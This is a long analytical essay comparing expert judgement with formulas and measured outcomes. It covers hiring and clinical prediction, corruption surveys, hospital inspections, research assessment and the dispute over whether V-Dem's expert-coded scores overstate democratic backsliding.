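A formula fitted to a judge's ratings keeps the judge's mistaken weights, and Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease shows how much that can matter. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients who later died, rating nine features of each biopsy and its overall severity. Vrieze reports that the overall ratings had no association with how long the patients lived. A formula fitted to survival, using the pathologists' ratings of the separate features, did predict it. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, formulas fitted to the overall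 ratings did no better than the pathologists. The pathologists could see the features that mattered but weighted them wrongly, and applying the same weights more consistently would not have improved their predictions.

### How bad can the weights be?

Dawes calls models of a judge and equally weighted sums *improper* because their weights are not fitted to the outcome. As an extreme example, he and Corrigan drew weights at random, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted, and applied the same weights to every case. For the first-year grades of Illinois graduate students, the average judge reached a correlation of 0.33, a model of the judge reached 0.50, and random weights averaged 0.51. For professors' later ratings of graduate students at Oregon, the figures were 0.19, 0.25 and 0.39. The experts' useful contribution was knowing which facts were good signs and which were bad,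 and with that knowledge almost any rule would work if applied consistently.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had used interviews, tests and group exercises to rate each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication. They had then rated how well the candidate suited the job overall. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in other ways. In one simulation, they drew seven random positive weights and used them for every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate, which imitates an assessor who changes her mind about what matters from one candidate to the next. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

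| Method of combining the seven ratings | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Fresh random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One random set of weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, the one-set method predicted better than the psychologists in all 10,000 runs, for both samples. At Company A, it did so in 77% of runs, but the average difference was trivial. The best-fitting weights deserve less attention because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same people.

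The table may not show that individual psychologists are erratic. At Company A, 26 assessors judged 231 candidates, or about nine each. Some of the inconsistency may come from assessors who each had steady views but disagreed with one another, and Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per assessor to separate this disagreement from inconsistency within each assessor. The results for the first Company B sample are also puzzling, because the assessors and the fresh random weights have the same average correlation, yet Yu and Kuncel report that the assessors did better in 91.5% of runs. Neither problem affects the comparison with equal weights, which needs no simulation. At Company B, an employer who had added up the psychologists' seven ratings would have predicted performance about twice as well as the psychologists did.

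### Ratings as ingredients

The seven ratings in that study and the pathologists' nine were all expert ratings. The formulas did better because they used those ratings more consistently. The Apgar score for newborn babies works in a similar way. A midwife or doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then adds up the marks.

Daniel Kahneman designed a new interview for recruits in the mid-1950s, when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of how well each recruit would do, and these impressions turned out to be nearly useless. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman chose six traits, wrote factual questions about each and told the interviewers to score one trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next. A fixed rule then combined the six scores. Scoring the traits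 one at a time helps keep a general liking for a recruit from raising all six scores.

The interviewers complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted commanders' later evaluations of the recruits much better than the old impressions had. The closing score did just as well as the sum, and Kahneman gave the two equal weight in the final mark.

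The same interviewers combined information well once they had gone through it one trait at a time, which complicates the idea that experts are good at rating details and bad at combining them. Kahneman changed the questions and the method of combining at the same time, so better questions may explain as much of the improvement over the old interviews as adding up the ratings does. Einhorn's biopsy study provides cleaner evidence on combination alone, because both comparisons used the same feature ratings from the pathologists.

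Research on offenders is similarly ambiguous. Many assessors now use *structured judgement*, in which they rate a fixed list of risk factors and then decide for themselves whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* notes that these lists predict about as well as statistical tools when researchers add up the items. In some studies the assessor's final decision was more accurate than the total, but too few studies have compared the two directly to rely on that result. Both structured methods avoid relying on unaided impressions, which have a poor record.

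Weights fitted to real outcomes may still improve predictions. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, a 2025 meta-analysis, describes 70 years of argument over how to judge which children are in danger. It cites a 2008 review of seven instruments in which the statistical ones predicted better than those based on professional consensus. A child protection agency can estimate weights from thousands of past cases, but someone rating national governments does not have that many.

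### From people to states

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone and colleagues, 2010) describes a formula built by the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. The team collected outbreaks of civil war, mass killing and democratic collapse between 1955 and 2003, and compared each affected country, two years before the instability began, with countries in the same region that stayed stable. They examined a great many possible causes, but the final model uses only four: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether several neighbouring states are in armed conflict, and whether the government discriminates against a minority. It classified over 80% of cases correctly. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split between hostile factions were at the greatest risk.

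The team also tested the model on years later than those used to fit it. More than 80% of the outbreaks between 1995 and 2004 happened in the 20% of countries that the model ranked most at risk. This was probably a slightly easier test than real forecasting, because the researchers chose their variables and regime categories after seeing most of the history.

An accuracy of 80% is also less useful to an official than it sounds. Suppose three of 160 countries will collapse within the forecast period. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries that collapse and 80% of those that stay stable would flag two or three of the three, but it would also flag about 31 of the 157 stable ones. Only about one warning in fourteen would be correct. Such warnings are useful for deciding where to send analysts, but they are a poor basis for evacuating an embassy.

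The model is also less objective than it looks. Infant mortality is counted or estimated, but the regime categories come from the Polity project, whose researchers read about each country and judge how open and competitive its politics are. So the strongest predictor in the best-known formula for political collapse is an expert rating, which the formula combines with other data using fixed weights.

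Goldstone and colleagues did not ask a panel of experts to forecast the same outbreaks, so their result does not show that the model would have beaten one. Philip Tetlock did compare experts with formulas. From the 1980s onwards he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a party would lose seats, gain seats or stay about where it was. The experts did little better than someone who gave each answer the same probability. They did worse than simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue, and far worse than formal statistical models. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but they were still less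 accurate than the statistical models. Kaufmann and Wittmann list Tetlock among the reviewers who found models more accurate than people.

Tetlock could score his experts because he had tens of thousands of forecasts about events with publicly recorded outcomes, such as elections and border wars. Many questions about institutions have neither a recorded outcome nor a large sample. A country's true level of corruption is never revealed, and there are fewer than 200 countries. Using 50 years of data on each one helps less than it seems to, because a country usually changes little from one year to the next.

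When there is no outcome to fit, the argument for consistency is stronger than the argument for fitted weights. If equal or even random weights can match an expert, a designer may still do well by choosing items whose direction is clear and adding them up. Kuncel and colleagues recommend something similar for jobs with few holders, which is to take the weights from earlier research or from several experts and apply them mechanically. Extending this to corruption or the risk from a new technology is an extrapolation, because in every contest where equal weights did well, researchers could check them against an outcome, and nobody can do that for these subjects.

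Critics of hiring formulas also say that the formulas become less accurate as jobs change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless something that predicted good performance starts to predict bad performance, and that the hiring literature contains no example of this. I find the reply convincing for managers, whose work has involved much the same things for decades, but it would be reckless to assume the same stability in a technology that did not exist five years ago.

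### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Psychologists now call any rare, decisive fact that a formula omits a *broken-leg cue*. Forecasts about countries can miss such facts too. For example, a president may die suddenly, and the task force's four variables would not reflect it.

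It seems sensible to let an expert overrule the formula when she has information it lacks, but she must recognise a real broken leg and leave the other cases alone. Suppose a formula gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right. An expert spots ten errors caused by broken legs and corrects them all, but she also reverses 60 other predictions because those cases look special to her. If she picked these no better than chance, the formula was right in about 42 of them and wrong in about 18. Reversing them loses a net 24 correct answers, so even with her ten corrections she gets 14 fewer right than the formula alone. About 25 such reversals would be enough to cancel out the ten corrections.

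The limited evidence suggests that people overrule formulas too often. Goldberg's judges assessed the 861 profiles again after seeing the answer from a simple rule, which added three test scales and subtracted two. According to Vrieze, they still did worse than if they had copied the rule. Vrieze also reports that, in general, letting clinicians overrule a formula makes its predictions worse. Yu and Kuncel suggest that this happens because warning signs make good stories and people see them where there are none. But the evidence comes mostly from diagnosis and personnel work, and *Betting Against the Odds*, which examines overrides in assessments of convicted offenders, calls the practice largely understudied. I don't think the evidence settles what an analyst should do on hearing that a president has died.

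If people can name the decisive fact in advance, they can write it into the rule, as Ofsted does with its conditions for the "strong" grade. Judges then need to override the rule only for facts that nobody thought of.

Experts are unlikely to give up the power to overrule formulas. *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a 2026 survey, found that most clinicians who combine several kinds of clinical information believe they are more accurate than a statistical method or AI. Earlier research cited in the survey found that clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Kuncel and colleagues propose that experts start from the formula's score, make only limited adjustments and write down the reason for each one. Their employer can then count how many of the adjustments were justified.

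## Checks of ratings against measured corruption, care and research

Expert ratings of corruption, hospitals and research cannot be checked against a recorded outcome, so researchers testing them have to measure something themselves. They also have to check that measurement, because it may contain errors or cover only part of what the experts rated.

### Guessing how many people pay bribes

*Are international databases on corruption reliable?* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2010) compares expert opinion with people's own experience of petty bribery in eight African countries. An earlier French version, *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* (2006), gives the details. Between 2001 and 2003, national statistics offices asked 35,534 adults in the countries' main cities whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. About 350 researchers,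 aid workers, senior officials and politicians each picked one of the countries and guessed what percentage of the people surveyed there had answered yes.

| City | Residents reporting corruption | Experts' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Abidjan, Ivory Coast | 16.5% | 58.2% |
| Antananarivo, Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Dakar, Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
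| Bamako, Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Lomé, Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Cotonou, Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Niamey, Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |

The experts guessed 52% on average and the residents reported 13%. About 94% of the experts guessed too high. This may be partly because it is hard to put a percentage on anything. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think the experts meant that petty corruption was very common, which was true. Similar surveys in Peru and Ecuador found rates of only 2% to 6%.

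The order of the countries matters more, because corruption indexes exist to rank them. The experts thought Ouagadougou had the least bribery, but its residents reported the third-highest rate. They thought Lomé had the most, but its residents reported the third-lowest rate. Across the eight cities, the correlation between the experts' guesses and the residents' reports was −0.13. With so few cities, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.76 to 0.63 if they are treated as a random sample. The result makes it unlikely that experts rank countries accurately on petty bribery, but they could still be moderately good at it.

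The survey is a decent measure of petty bribery, though some people may have hidden what happened to them. To bring the true average up to the experts' 52%, three in four victims would have had to stay silent. To match the experts' ranking as well, people in Lomé would have had to hide far more than people in Ouagadougou. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud considered this possibility, since Togo was an authoritarian state. But fewer than 10% of Lomé's respondents said democracy worked well in their country, against an average of 61%, so they did not seem afraid to criticise the government. People might still have hidden bribes out of shame, which the interviewers tried to reduce by asking whether they had been "victims", whoever had suggested the payment.

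Experts who said they knew governance well guessed about 6 points lower than the others, but still overestimated by 38 points on average. Those who said they knew the country well guessed about 6 points higher, although an analysis of the first 250 replies had found no such effect. Experts who wanted the state to leave the economy alone also guessed about 6 points higher than those who wanted it to play a major part. Guesses did not differ clearly between experts from Africa and those from rich countries. The experts' political views and backgrounds explained little of the variation between them, and they disagreed widely even about the same city.

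### The dispute over the Worldwide Governance Indicators

Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and other economists built the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score countries on six aspects of government. The corruption indicator combines many sources, mostly the opinions of experts and business people. One source is the World Bank staff's own ratings of poor countries, which IDA also uses to help divide up its money.

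Kaufmann, Kraay and their colleagues argue that corruption can hardly ever be measured directly because it is illegal and hidden, and that informed opinion is a good substitute. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud reply that surveys can measure petty bribery, as theirs did. They add that if corruption could not be measured, there would be no way to test whether informed opinion matches it.

A better argument for the indicator is that it is meant to cover grand corruption and "state capture", in which powerful interests use the state for their own benefit. A shopkeeper in Cotonou knows whether a clerk wanted money for a permit, but she is unlikely to know whether a minister took a share of a port contract, while a banker or a diplomat might. On this view, experts and households disagree because they see different kinds of corruption, and a country whose clerks are honest can still have dishonest ministers.

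Razafindrakoto and Roubaud measured only petty bribery, so their study cannot refute this, but one of their results counts against it. They asked the experts about ordinary people's encounters with officials, yet the experts' guesses followed the World Bank's general indicator quite closely, with a correlation of 0.67 once both run in the same direction. The experts seem to have answered a narrow question from a broad impression of the country. That impression may be right about ministers, but ratings made this way will not show when a country's clerks are less corrupt than its ministers.

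Defenders of the indicators also point out that the different sources agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when raters share a bias, and these raters have many chances to influence one another. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud note that analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit adjusted their judgement using Transparency International's corruption index, which draws on many of the same sources as the World Bank's. Kaufmann's team drops any source that openly copies another, but it cannot detect undisclosed borrowing.

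The method of combining the sources makes this worse because it gives more weight to sources that agree with the rest, which is sensible only if their errors are independent. Household survey results tend to differ from expert ratings, so the surveys got an average weight of only 8% in 2002. If the experts share a mistake, the formula treats the one source that could correct it as unreliable. Kaufmann and his colleagues found that the indicators become substantially less precise when errors are related.

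Kaufmann and Kraay have been more careful about precision than many of the people who use their scores. The Millennium Challenge Account, an American aid fund, required countries to score above the median on control of corruption. Of the 74 countries eligible in its first year, 17 were clearly above the median and 11 clearly below. Given the indicator's margins of error, the other 46 were too close to the median to place with reasonable confidence, a problem Kaufmann and Kraay had warned about.

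To test whether experts favoured left-wing or right-wing governments, the team compared several expert sources with a large survey of businesses. Only the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, consistently favoured the right, and the effect was modest. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud object that business people are not a neutral standard, and that the test included none of their eight countries. The second objection is stronger, because a bias that is small worldwide could still matter for poor countries that outsiders know little about.

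The political scientist Mihály Fazekas has proposed measuring high-level corruption from records of government purchasing. His indicators count warning signs in individual contracts, such as a single bidder or a tender advertised for only a few days, and a fixed rule combines them into a composite score. The method covers the ministers and port contracts that household surveys miss, and it can distinguish one ministry from another. But someone still has to judge whether a single bid suggests corruption. A remote town may attract one bidder because only one firm works there, and a corrupt official can hide a rigged tender by having a friend's company submit a losing bid.

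### Digging up the road

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) used a much better criterion, though it tested villagers rather than experts. Olken studied 477 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to build gravel roads with government money, typically for about $8,800. When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each and measured the rock, sand and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers in other villages about prices and workers about their pay. Olken worked out what each road should have cost and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

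Some sand blows off the truck even when everyone is honest. Olken's team therefore built four test roads and measured the materials before and after to estimate normal losses. An error in that estimate would change the average amount counted as missing but would hardly affect the comparison between villages.

Surveyors also asked 3,691 villagers how likely it was that the road project involved corruption. Their answers were linked to the missing money, but too weakly to distinguish from chance. The link became clearer when Olken adjusted for how corrupt each villager thought the president of Indonesia was, since some people suspect everybody. Even then, an increase of one tenth in the missing money raised the chance that a villager suspected corruption by only 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 36%. At that rate, the chance would be about 3 points higher for a project with an average amount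 of theft than for a completely honest one.

Olken tested whether errors in his own measurements had weakened the link. He split the holes and price quotations for each road into two random halves, estimated the missing money from each half, and used one estimate to correct for errors in the other. In one version of the analysis, the coefficient rose only from 0.109 to 0.128, which suggests that the link was weak mainly because of the villagers' ratings, not the engineers' measurements.

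The villagers noticed when the project paid too much for materials, but not when it received less gravel than it had paid for. Most people in a village know the price of sand, while even a trained engineer has to measure a road to tell how much sand it contains. The thieves appear to have known this, since prices were not inflated on average and practically all the missing money came from overstated quantities.

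The errors in the villagers' answers also followed patterns. Within the same village, where everyone was judging the same road, people with more education suspected more corruption. People in more ethnically mixed villages also suspected more corruption, but the engineers found less money missing there, so a researcher using only the survey would have drawn the opposite conclusion about diversity and corruption. Few of the villages were very mixed, so this result is too weak a basis for a theory of diversity. Olken suggests that people in mixed villages trusted each other less, went to more meetings about the project and so monitored the spending more closely.

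His study was also part of an experiment in reducing theft. Telling a village that government auditors were certain to come cut the missing money by about 0.3 standard deviations, but villagers' suspicions fell by much less. In other villages, organisers handed out hundreds of invitations to meetings about the accounts. This had almost no effect on the missing money, but suspicion rose in some versions of the analysis. An official who judged the two policies only by villagers' opinions would have missed much of the audits' benefit and might have thought the meetings had made corruption worse.

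### When inspectors and indicators disagree

Researchers have compared a composite with expert ratings of England's hospitals, but neither is as good a measurement as Olken's. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, introduced Intelligent Monitoring in 2013. It scored every NHS hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals) on about 150 indicators. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. The CQC then placed each trust in one of six bands, based on its total as a percentage of the maximum possible. For example, if all 150 indicators applied to a trust, the maximum would be 300. Eleven risks and five elevated risks would make 21 points, or 7%, which was just enough for the highest-risk band.

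*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) matched these scores with the results of 103 later inspections. On average, the inspections took place 77 days after the score, so the hospitals had little time to change.

| Risk score before the inspection | Inspected and rated good or outstanding | Inspected and rated requires improvement or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 |
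| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 |

Inspectors gave poor ratings to 78% of the high-risk trusts and 81% of the low-risk ones, so dividing trusts this way by score did not help predict their ratings. Griffiths and colleagues also report that the score was right in only 47.6% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because inspectors rated 80% of all the trusts poorly, so predicting a poor rating every time would have been right in 80% of cases without any information about the hospitals.

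The score did slightly better at finding the very worst trusts. In the top band, inspectors rated 6 of 27 inadequate, or 22%, compared with 7 of 76, or 9%, in the other bands. The score still missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts, and this dividing line was the most favourable of several the researchers tried. They conclude that the CQC could not use the tool to decide which hospitals to inspect first. The evidence supports them on separating good hospitals from poor ones, but 13 cases are too few to tell whether the score can find the worst. If you picked one inadequate trust and one other trust at random, the inadequate one would have the worse score about 62% of the time, but the margin of error runs from 45% to 78%.

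It is tempting to conclude that the indicators failed, but the numbers alone cannot show whether the indicators or the inspectors were wrong. When two scores both contain random errors, the correlation between them follows a simple rule:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the indicators measured the quality of care perfectly and the inspectors' ratings had a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation between the two would be √0.3, or about 0.55. It would be the same if the ratings were perfect and the indicators had a reliability of 0.3. Both could also be perfectly reliable and still disagree, because they measure different things. An inspector may notice a ward where nobody answers the call bells, while the trust's figures average that ward with fifty others.

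Griffiths and colleagues consider all of these explanations. They also suggest that weighting the indicators equally may have hidden the useful ones, and propose using machine learning to look for a better combination. But 103 inspections are enough to set weights for only about six of the 150 indicators, by Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per item.

The comparison only partly set facts against opinions. The indicators included surveys of staff and patients and reports from whistle-blowers. Inspectors rated individual services, and a formula combined those ratings into one for the whole trust.

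Sending a second team of inspectors to the same hospital, without telling them the first team's rating, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the inspectors. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues ran a cheaper test in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (2017). They asked inspectors to rate ten short descriptions of care taken from CQC reports. Inspectors agreed much more on some descriptions than on others, and groups were more consistent than individuals, as one would expect from averaging. On a real visit, inspectors also choose which wards to look at and whom to talk to, so they may well agree less than they did in the study.

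The CQC later replaced Intelligent Monitoring and, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, told a parliamentary committee that it had looked for the indicators, and combinations of indicators, most strongly related to its inspectors' ratings. This should better predict those ratings, including any mistakes the inspectors share. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) instead used patients' own feedback, combined for each provider. Patients see things that are missing from administrative data, though many cannot tell whether they received the right treatment.

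### Citations and the judgement of academics

Britain distributes much of its university research funding through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics read publications and grade them on a scale of up to four stars. Reading tens of thousands of papers is slow and expensive. Counting their citations would be a much cheaper substitute if it produced the same results.

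*The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review led by James Wilsdon, compared panel grades with citation measures for individual papers, found low agreement, and advised against replacing the panels with metrics. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) argued that the comparison should use whole institutions rather than individual papers, because the REF exists to assess institutions. It made that comparison and found that citations agreed with the panels quite well in some fields, especially physics, clinical medicine and public health.

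Both results can be correct. Suppose that differences between universities account for a tenth of the variation in panel grades for papers, and also a tenth of the variation in their citations. Another fifth reflects the merit of the particular paper, which both methods detect. The remaining 70% comes from factors that affect only one method, such as a reviewer's taste or a paper's luck in becoming fashionable. The correlation between grades and citations for single papers is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Averaging over many papers removes most of the taste and luck but keeps the differences between universities, so the correlation rises to 0.76 for universities that submit 20 papers each and to 0.94 for those that submit 100.

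But a history department that specialises in a small subject may get few citations for everything it publishes. In the same example, suppose that each university's subjects add an error shared by all its papers, with half the variance of the real differences between universities. The correlation for 100 papers then falls from 0.94 to about 0.77. Comparing papers only with others in the same field reduces this error, but citation rates can still differ between specialisms within a field.

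Size can also make ratings and citations seem to agree more than they do. Large universities publish more papers of every kind, so the numbers of excellent papers and of highly cited papers will rise together even if citations are a poor guide to quality. Traag and Waltman examined both totals and percentages. Percentages are the fairer test of whether citations can identify better research, though totals matter for dividing money, because a bigger department gets more of it.

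The panels' reliability limits how closely any metric can match their grades. If two reviewers independently grade the same papers and their grades correlate at 0.4, a perfect measure of what they agree on would correlate with one reviewer's grades at only √0.4, or 0.63. A metric that reaches 0.45 may therefore be much better than it looks. It would be unfair to reject it for disagreeing with one reviewer while accepting a second reviewer, who would reach only 0.4.

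The REF publishes only one set of results, so Traag and Waltman had to use a statistical model to estimate how much the panels' grades might have varied. Italy's research assessment allows a more direct test because it recorded two reviewers' separate scores for a sample of papers. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) found that in some fields the metrics agreed with a reviewer about as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other. In those fields, replacing a reviewer with a metric would probably change an institution's result no more than switching to a different reviewer would.

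Citations and grades may also agree for the wrong reason, if academics both cite and praise work because it comes from a well-known university.

### What raters could see

People in these studies judged best when they could observe something directly and compare it with something familiar, as the villagers could with the price of sand. They were much worse at judging things they could not see, such as the amount of gravel under a road or the number of strangers who had paid a bribe. In both cases they seem to have relied on a general impression, of their neighbours or of the country. The hospital studies cannot show which features inspectors rate well, because they include no independent measurement of the care.

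Users of an expert rating should ask how the expert could have learned the answer. This is harder to establish for democracy ratings, because few people can see whether a president privately pressures judges, even though election results are public.

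## The dispute over whether democracy is declining

In its report on 2022, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) said that the average person in the world had no more democracy than in 1986. V-Dem is a research consortium based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and its scores rely heavily on expert judgement. In their 2024 paper *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, the American political scientists Little and Meng looked for the same decline in election results, constitutions and other records, and found little sign of it. "Backsliding" is the usual term for governments weakening the institutions that keep a country democratic.

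The change in dispute is small. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues reply to Little and Meng in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They average V-Dem's main index across 167 countries, counting each country equally, and find that it fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022 on a scale from 0 to 1. V-Dem's headline findings are gloomier partly because they weight countries by population, which gives India nearly 18% of the total weight.

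### How V-Dem turns answers into a score

V-Dem has over 4,200 country experts. They are typically academics, and most are citizens or residents of the country they rate. Five to ten experts usually answer each question about a country in a given year. One question asks whether, all things considered, a national election was free and fair. The lowest of the five answers, 0, means the election was fundamentally flawed. The highest, 4, allows for some human error if it was largely unintentional and had no significant consequences. Experts' answers to the same question typically have a standard deviation of 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly one point.

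One expert's 2 may be another's 3, so V-Dem does not simply average the answers. It uses a measurement model, which Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) set out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. A simplified version is

probability that a coder answers k or lower = Φ(τₖ − βz)

Here z is the country's hidden level on the question, τₖ is the coder's own threshold for rating above k, β is the coder's reliability, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose z is 0.5 and two coders each have a β of 1. If the strict coder's threshold for giving at least a 3 is 1.0 and the lenient coder's is 0, the strict coder will give at least a 3 31% of the time and the lenient coder 69% of the time. The same z can therefore lead the strict coder to give a 2 and the lenient coder to give a 3.

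The model estimates the thresholds by comparing coders with each other, and V-Dem also gives the coders fictional cases to rate. Coders whose answers tend to move in the opposite direction from their colleagues' get a lower β and count for less. Where coders disagree, the estimate usually has a wider margin of error.

V-Dem then combines the answers into broader scores. Its electoral democracy index has five parts. Two are factual measures, the share of citizens who can vote and whether the country elects its officials. The other three, clean elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association, are based on the experts' answers. The index is the average of two numbers, a weighted sum of the five parts and the product of all five, so the product is zero if a country scores zero on any part.

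Suppose every coder becomes stricter between 2010 and 2020, raising all her thresholds by 0.3. With β at 1, the formula depends only on the difference between τ and z, so this has the same effect as a fall of 0.3 in every country's z. V-Dem's model assumes that each coder's standards stay constant, so it would show a worldwide decline.

Multiplication can magnify the error. A country that scores 1 on both factual parts and 0.9 on each of the three expert-coded parts has a product of 0.73. If stricter standards lower each expert-coded score by 0.05, the product falls to 0.61.

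*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* is a reply by Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues, a group that includes leaders of V-Dem. They concede that the model probably could not correct for coders who all become stricter together, but they point to other safeguards. Since 2020, newly recruited experts on recent years have also rated selected dates back to 1900. A recruit who applies the same strict standard to 1990 and 2023 lowers both scores without changing the trend. This is less reassuring for coders who joined earlier and add one year at a time.

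Human rights scores have the same problem. Little and Meng cite the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who argued in 2014 that monitors had become better at finding abuses, so experts who read their reports rated governments more harshly. Fariss built a model that allows for standards changing over time, but it needs some facts that changing standards do not affect.

### What Little and Meng counted

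Little and Meng define democracy mainly by free and fair elections whose losers accept the result, and they look for objective indicators of it. They first ask whether governing parties still lose elections, since banning opponents, controlling the media and putting loyalists in charge of the count are all ways to avoid losing.

Governing parties lost elections increasingly often between 1980 and 2000, and Little and Meng see no obvious trend since. Winners' shares of votes and legislative seats have, if anything, fallen. A score for whether several parties could legally compete and voters had a choice rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 during the 1990s and then stayed roughly level.

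Limits on leaders have not become rarer either. The share of countries with constitutional term limits has been flat in recent decades, and rules for removing or replacing a leader have become slightly more common. Between 2000 and 2018, term limits barred incumbents from running again in 234 cases. In 60 of these, the incumbent seriously tried to stay in office, and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. All 60 attempts were in authoritarian or partly democratic regimes.

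The number of journalists in jail for their work has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered has fallen since around 2008.

Little and Meng rescaled 12 indicators to run from 0 to 1 and took a simple average for each country and year. They left out the data on journalists because those start only in 1992 and are zero for most countries in most years. The composite rose steeply at the end of the Cold War, as the expert-coded indexes did. After 2000, the expert-coded scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries' freedom since the 1970s, declined modestly, while the composite generally kept rising, though more slowly. In 2020 the composite was close to its highest level.

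Little and Meng checked whether gains in some countries were hiding losses in others. Looking at democracies and autocracies separately made little difference, and large changes in either direction had become less common.

These counts are better at ruling out a large decline than a small one. Suppose governing parties lose a third of elections and the yearly figure covers 170 countries. If each result were an independent draw, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. V-Dem's average fell by about 7% of its 2012 value, and a proportional fall in turnover would take it from 33% to 31%, which is too small a change to detect in the data. Little and Meng can reasonably doubt a worldwide collapse, but flat turnover is weak evidence against a decline as small as the one in V-Dem's average.

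### Stricter coders or subtler leaders

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the divergence, and both may be partly true. The first is that coders have become more pessimistic together. Their formal model of this reduces to

change in average score = real change + change in the coders' common bias

The bias experts share could grow because phones and social media expose abuses that would once have stayed hidden, or because experts now judge the same behaviour more severely. Many experts live in the United States, and alarm about their own country might affect how they see other countries. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman, 2024) adds that vivid stories and heavy media coverage make an outcome come to mind more easily, so people may overestimate how likely it is.

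Coverage of backsliding certainly increased. In a database of backsliding events that Little and Meng use, the average number of reported events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. But more actual backsliding would also produce more reports. Knutsen and colleagues reply that 10-year declines in V-Dem's index became more common from about 2000, years before the surge in academic articles on backsliding. This timing makes it harder to attribute the declines to the articles' influence on experts, although experts' standards could have changed for other reasons.

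The second explanation is that leaders now attack democracy in ways the records miss. A president who would once have banned an opposition party might now have friendly businessmen buy the television stations. Little and Meng doubt that this explains everything, because leaders who had become better at subtle methods should be winning more elections by larger margins.

This is Little and Meng's best argument, but it assumes that incumbents' other advantages have stayed the same. Suppose governments would have lost 35% of fair elections in 2000 and would lose 45% now because voters are angrier. If unfair tactics now save governments in 10% of elections, turnover stays at 35% and the unfairness does not show up in the turnover rate. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility and say they know of no evidence for it.

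Little and Meng "cannot rule out" that democracy is declining "exclusively in ways that require subjective judgment to detect", but they think existing evidence does not justify that claim.

### Losses that no election shows

Freedom House answers that the records cover too little of democracy. Its own ratings of elections have hardly changed since the mid-2000s, while its ratings of freedom of expression, the rule of law and freedom of association have fallen. V-Dem's results are similar. Knutsen and colleagues report that in countries with significant declines, election items are the least likely to fall, while expression, censorship and the repression of civil society are among those that fall most often. So the two sides agree fairly well about elections, and most of the disagreement concerns civil liberties.

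Counts of attacks on journalists can be seriously misleading about press freedom, because a government that has closed newspapers has fewer journalists left to attack. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 killings in Russia before 2010 and six from then until the early 2020s, even though the state drove independent media out of the country during the later period.

When Freedom House gave Nicaragua 0 out of 4 for media freedom in 2022, the country had only two journalists in prison and two recorded as murdered since 1993. The year before, the government had overseen the closure of 20 independent outlets. It had also seized newspapers' ink and paper.

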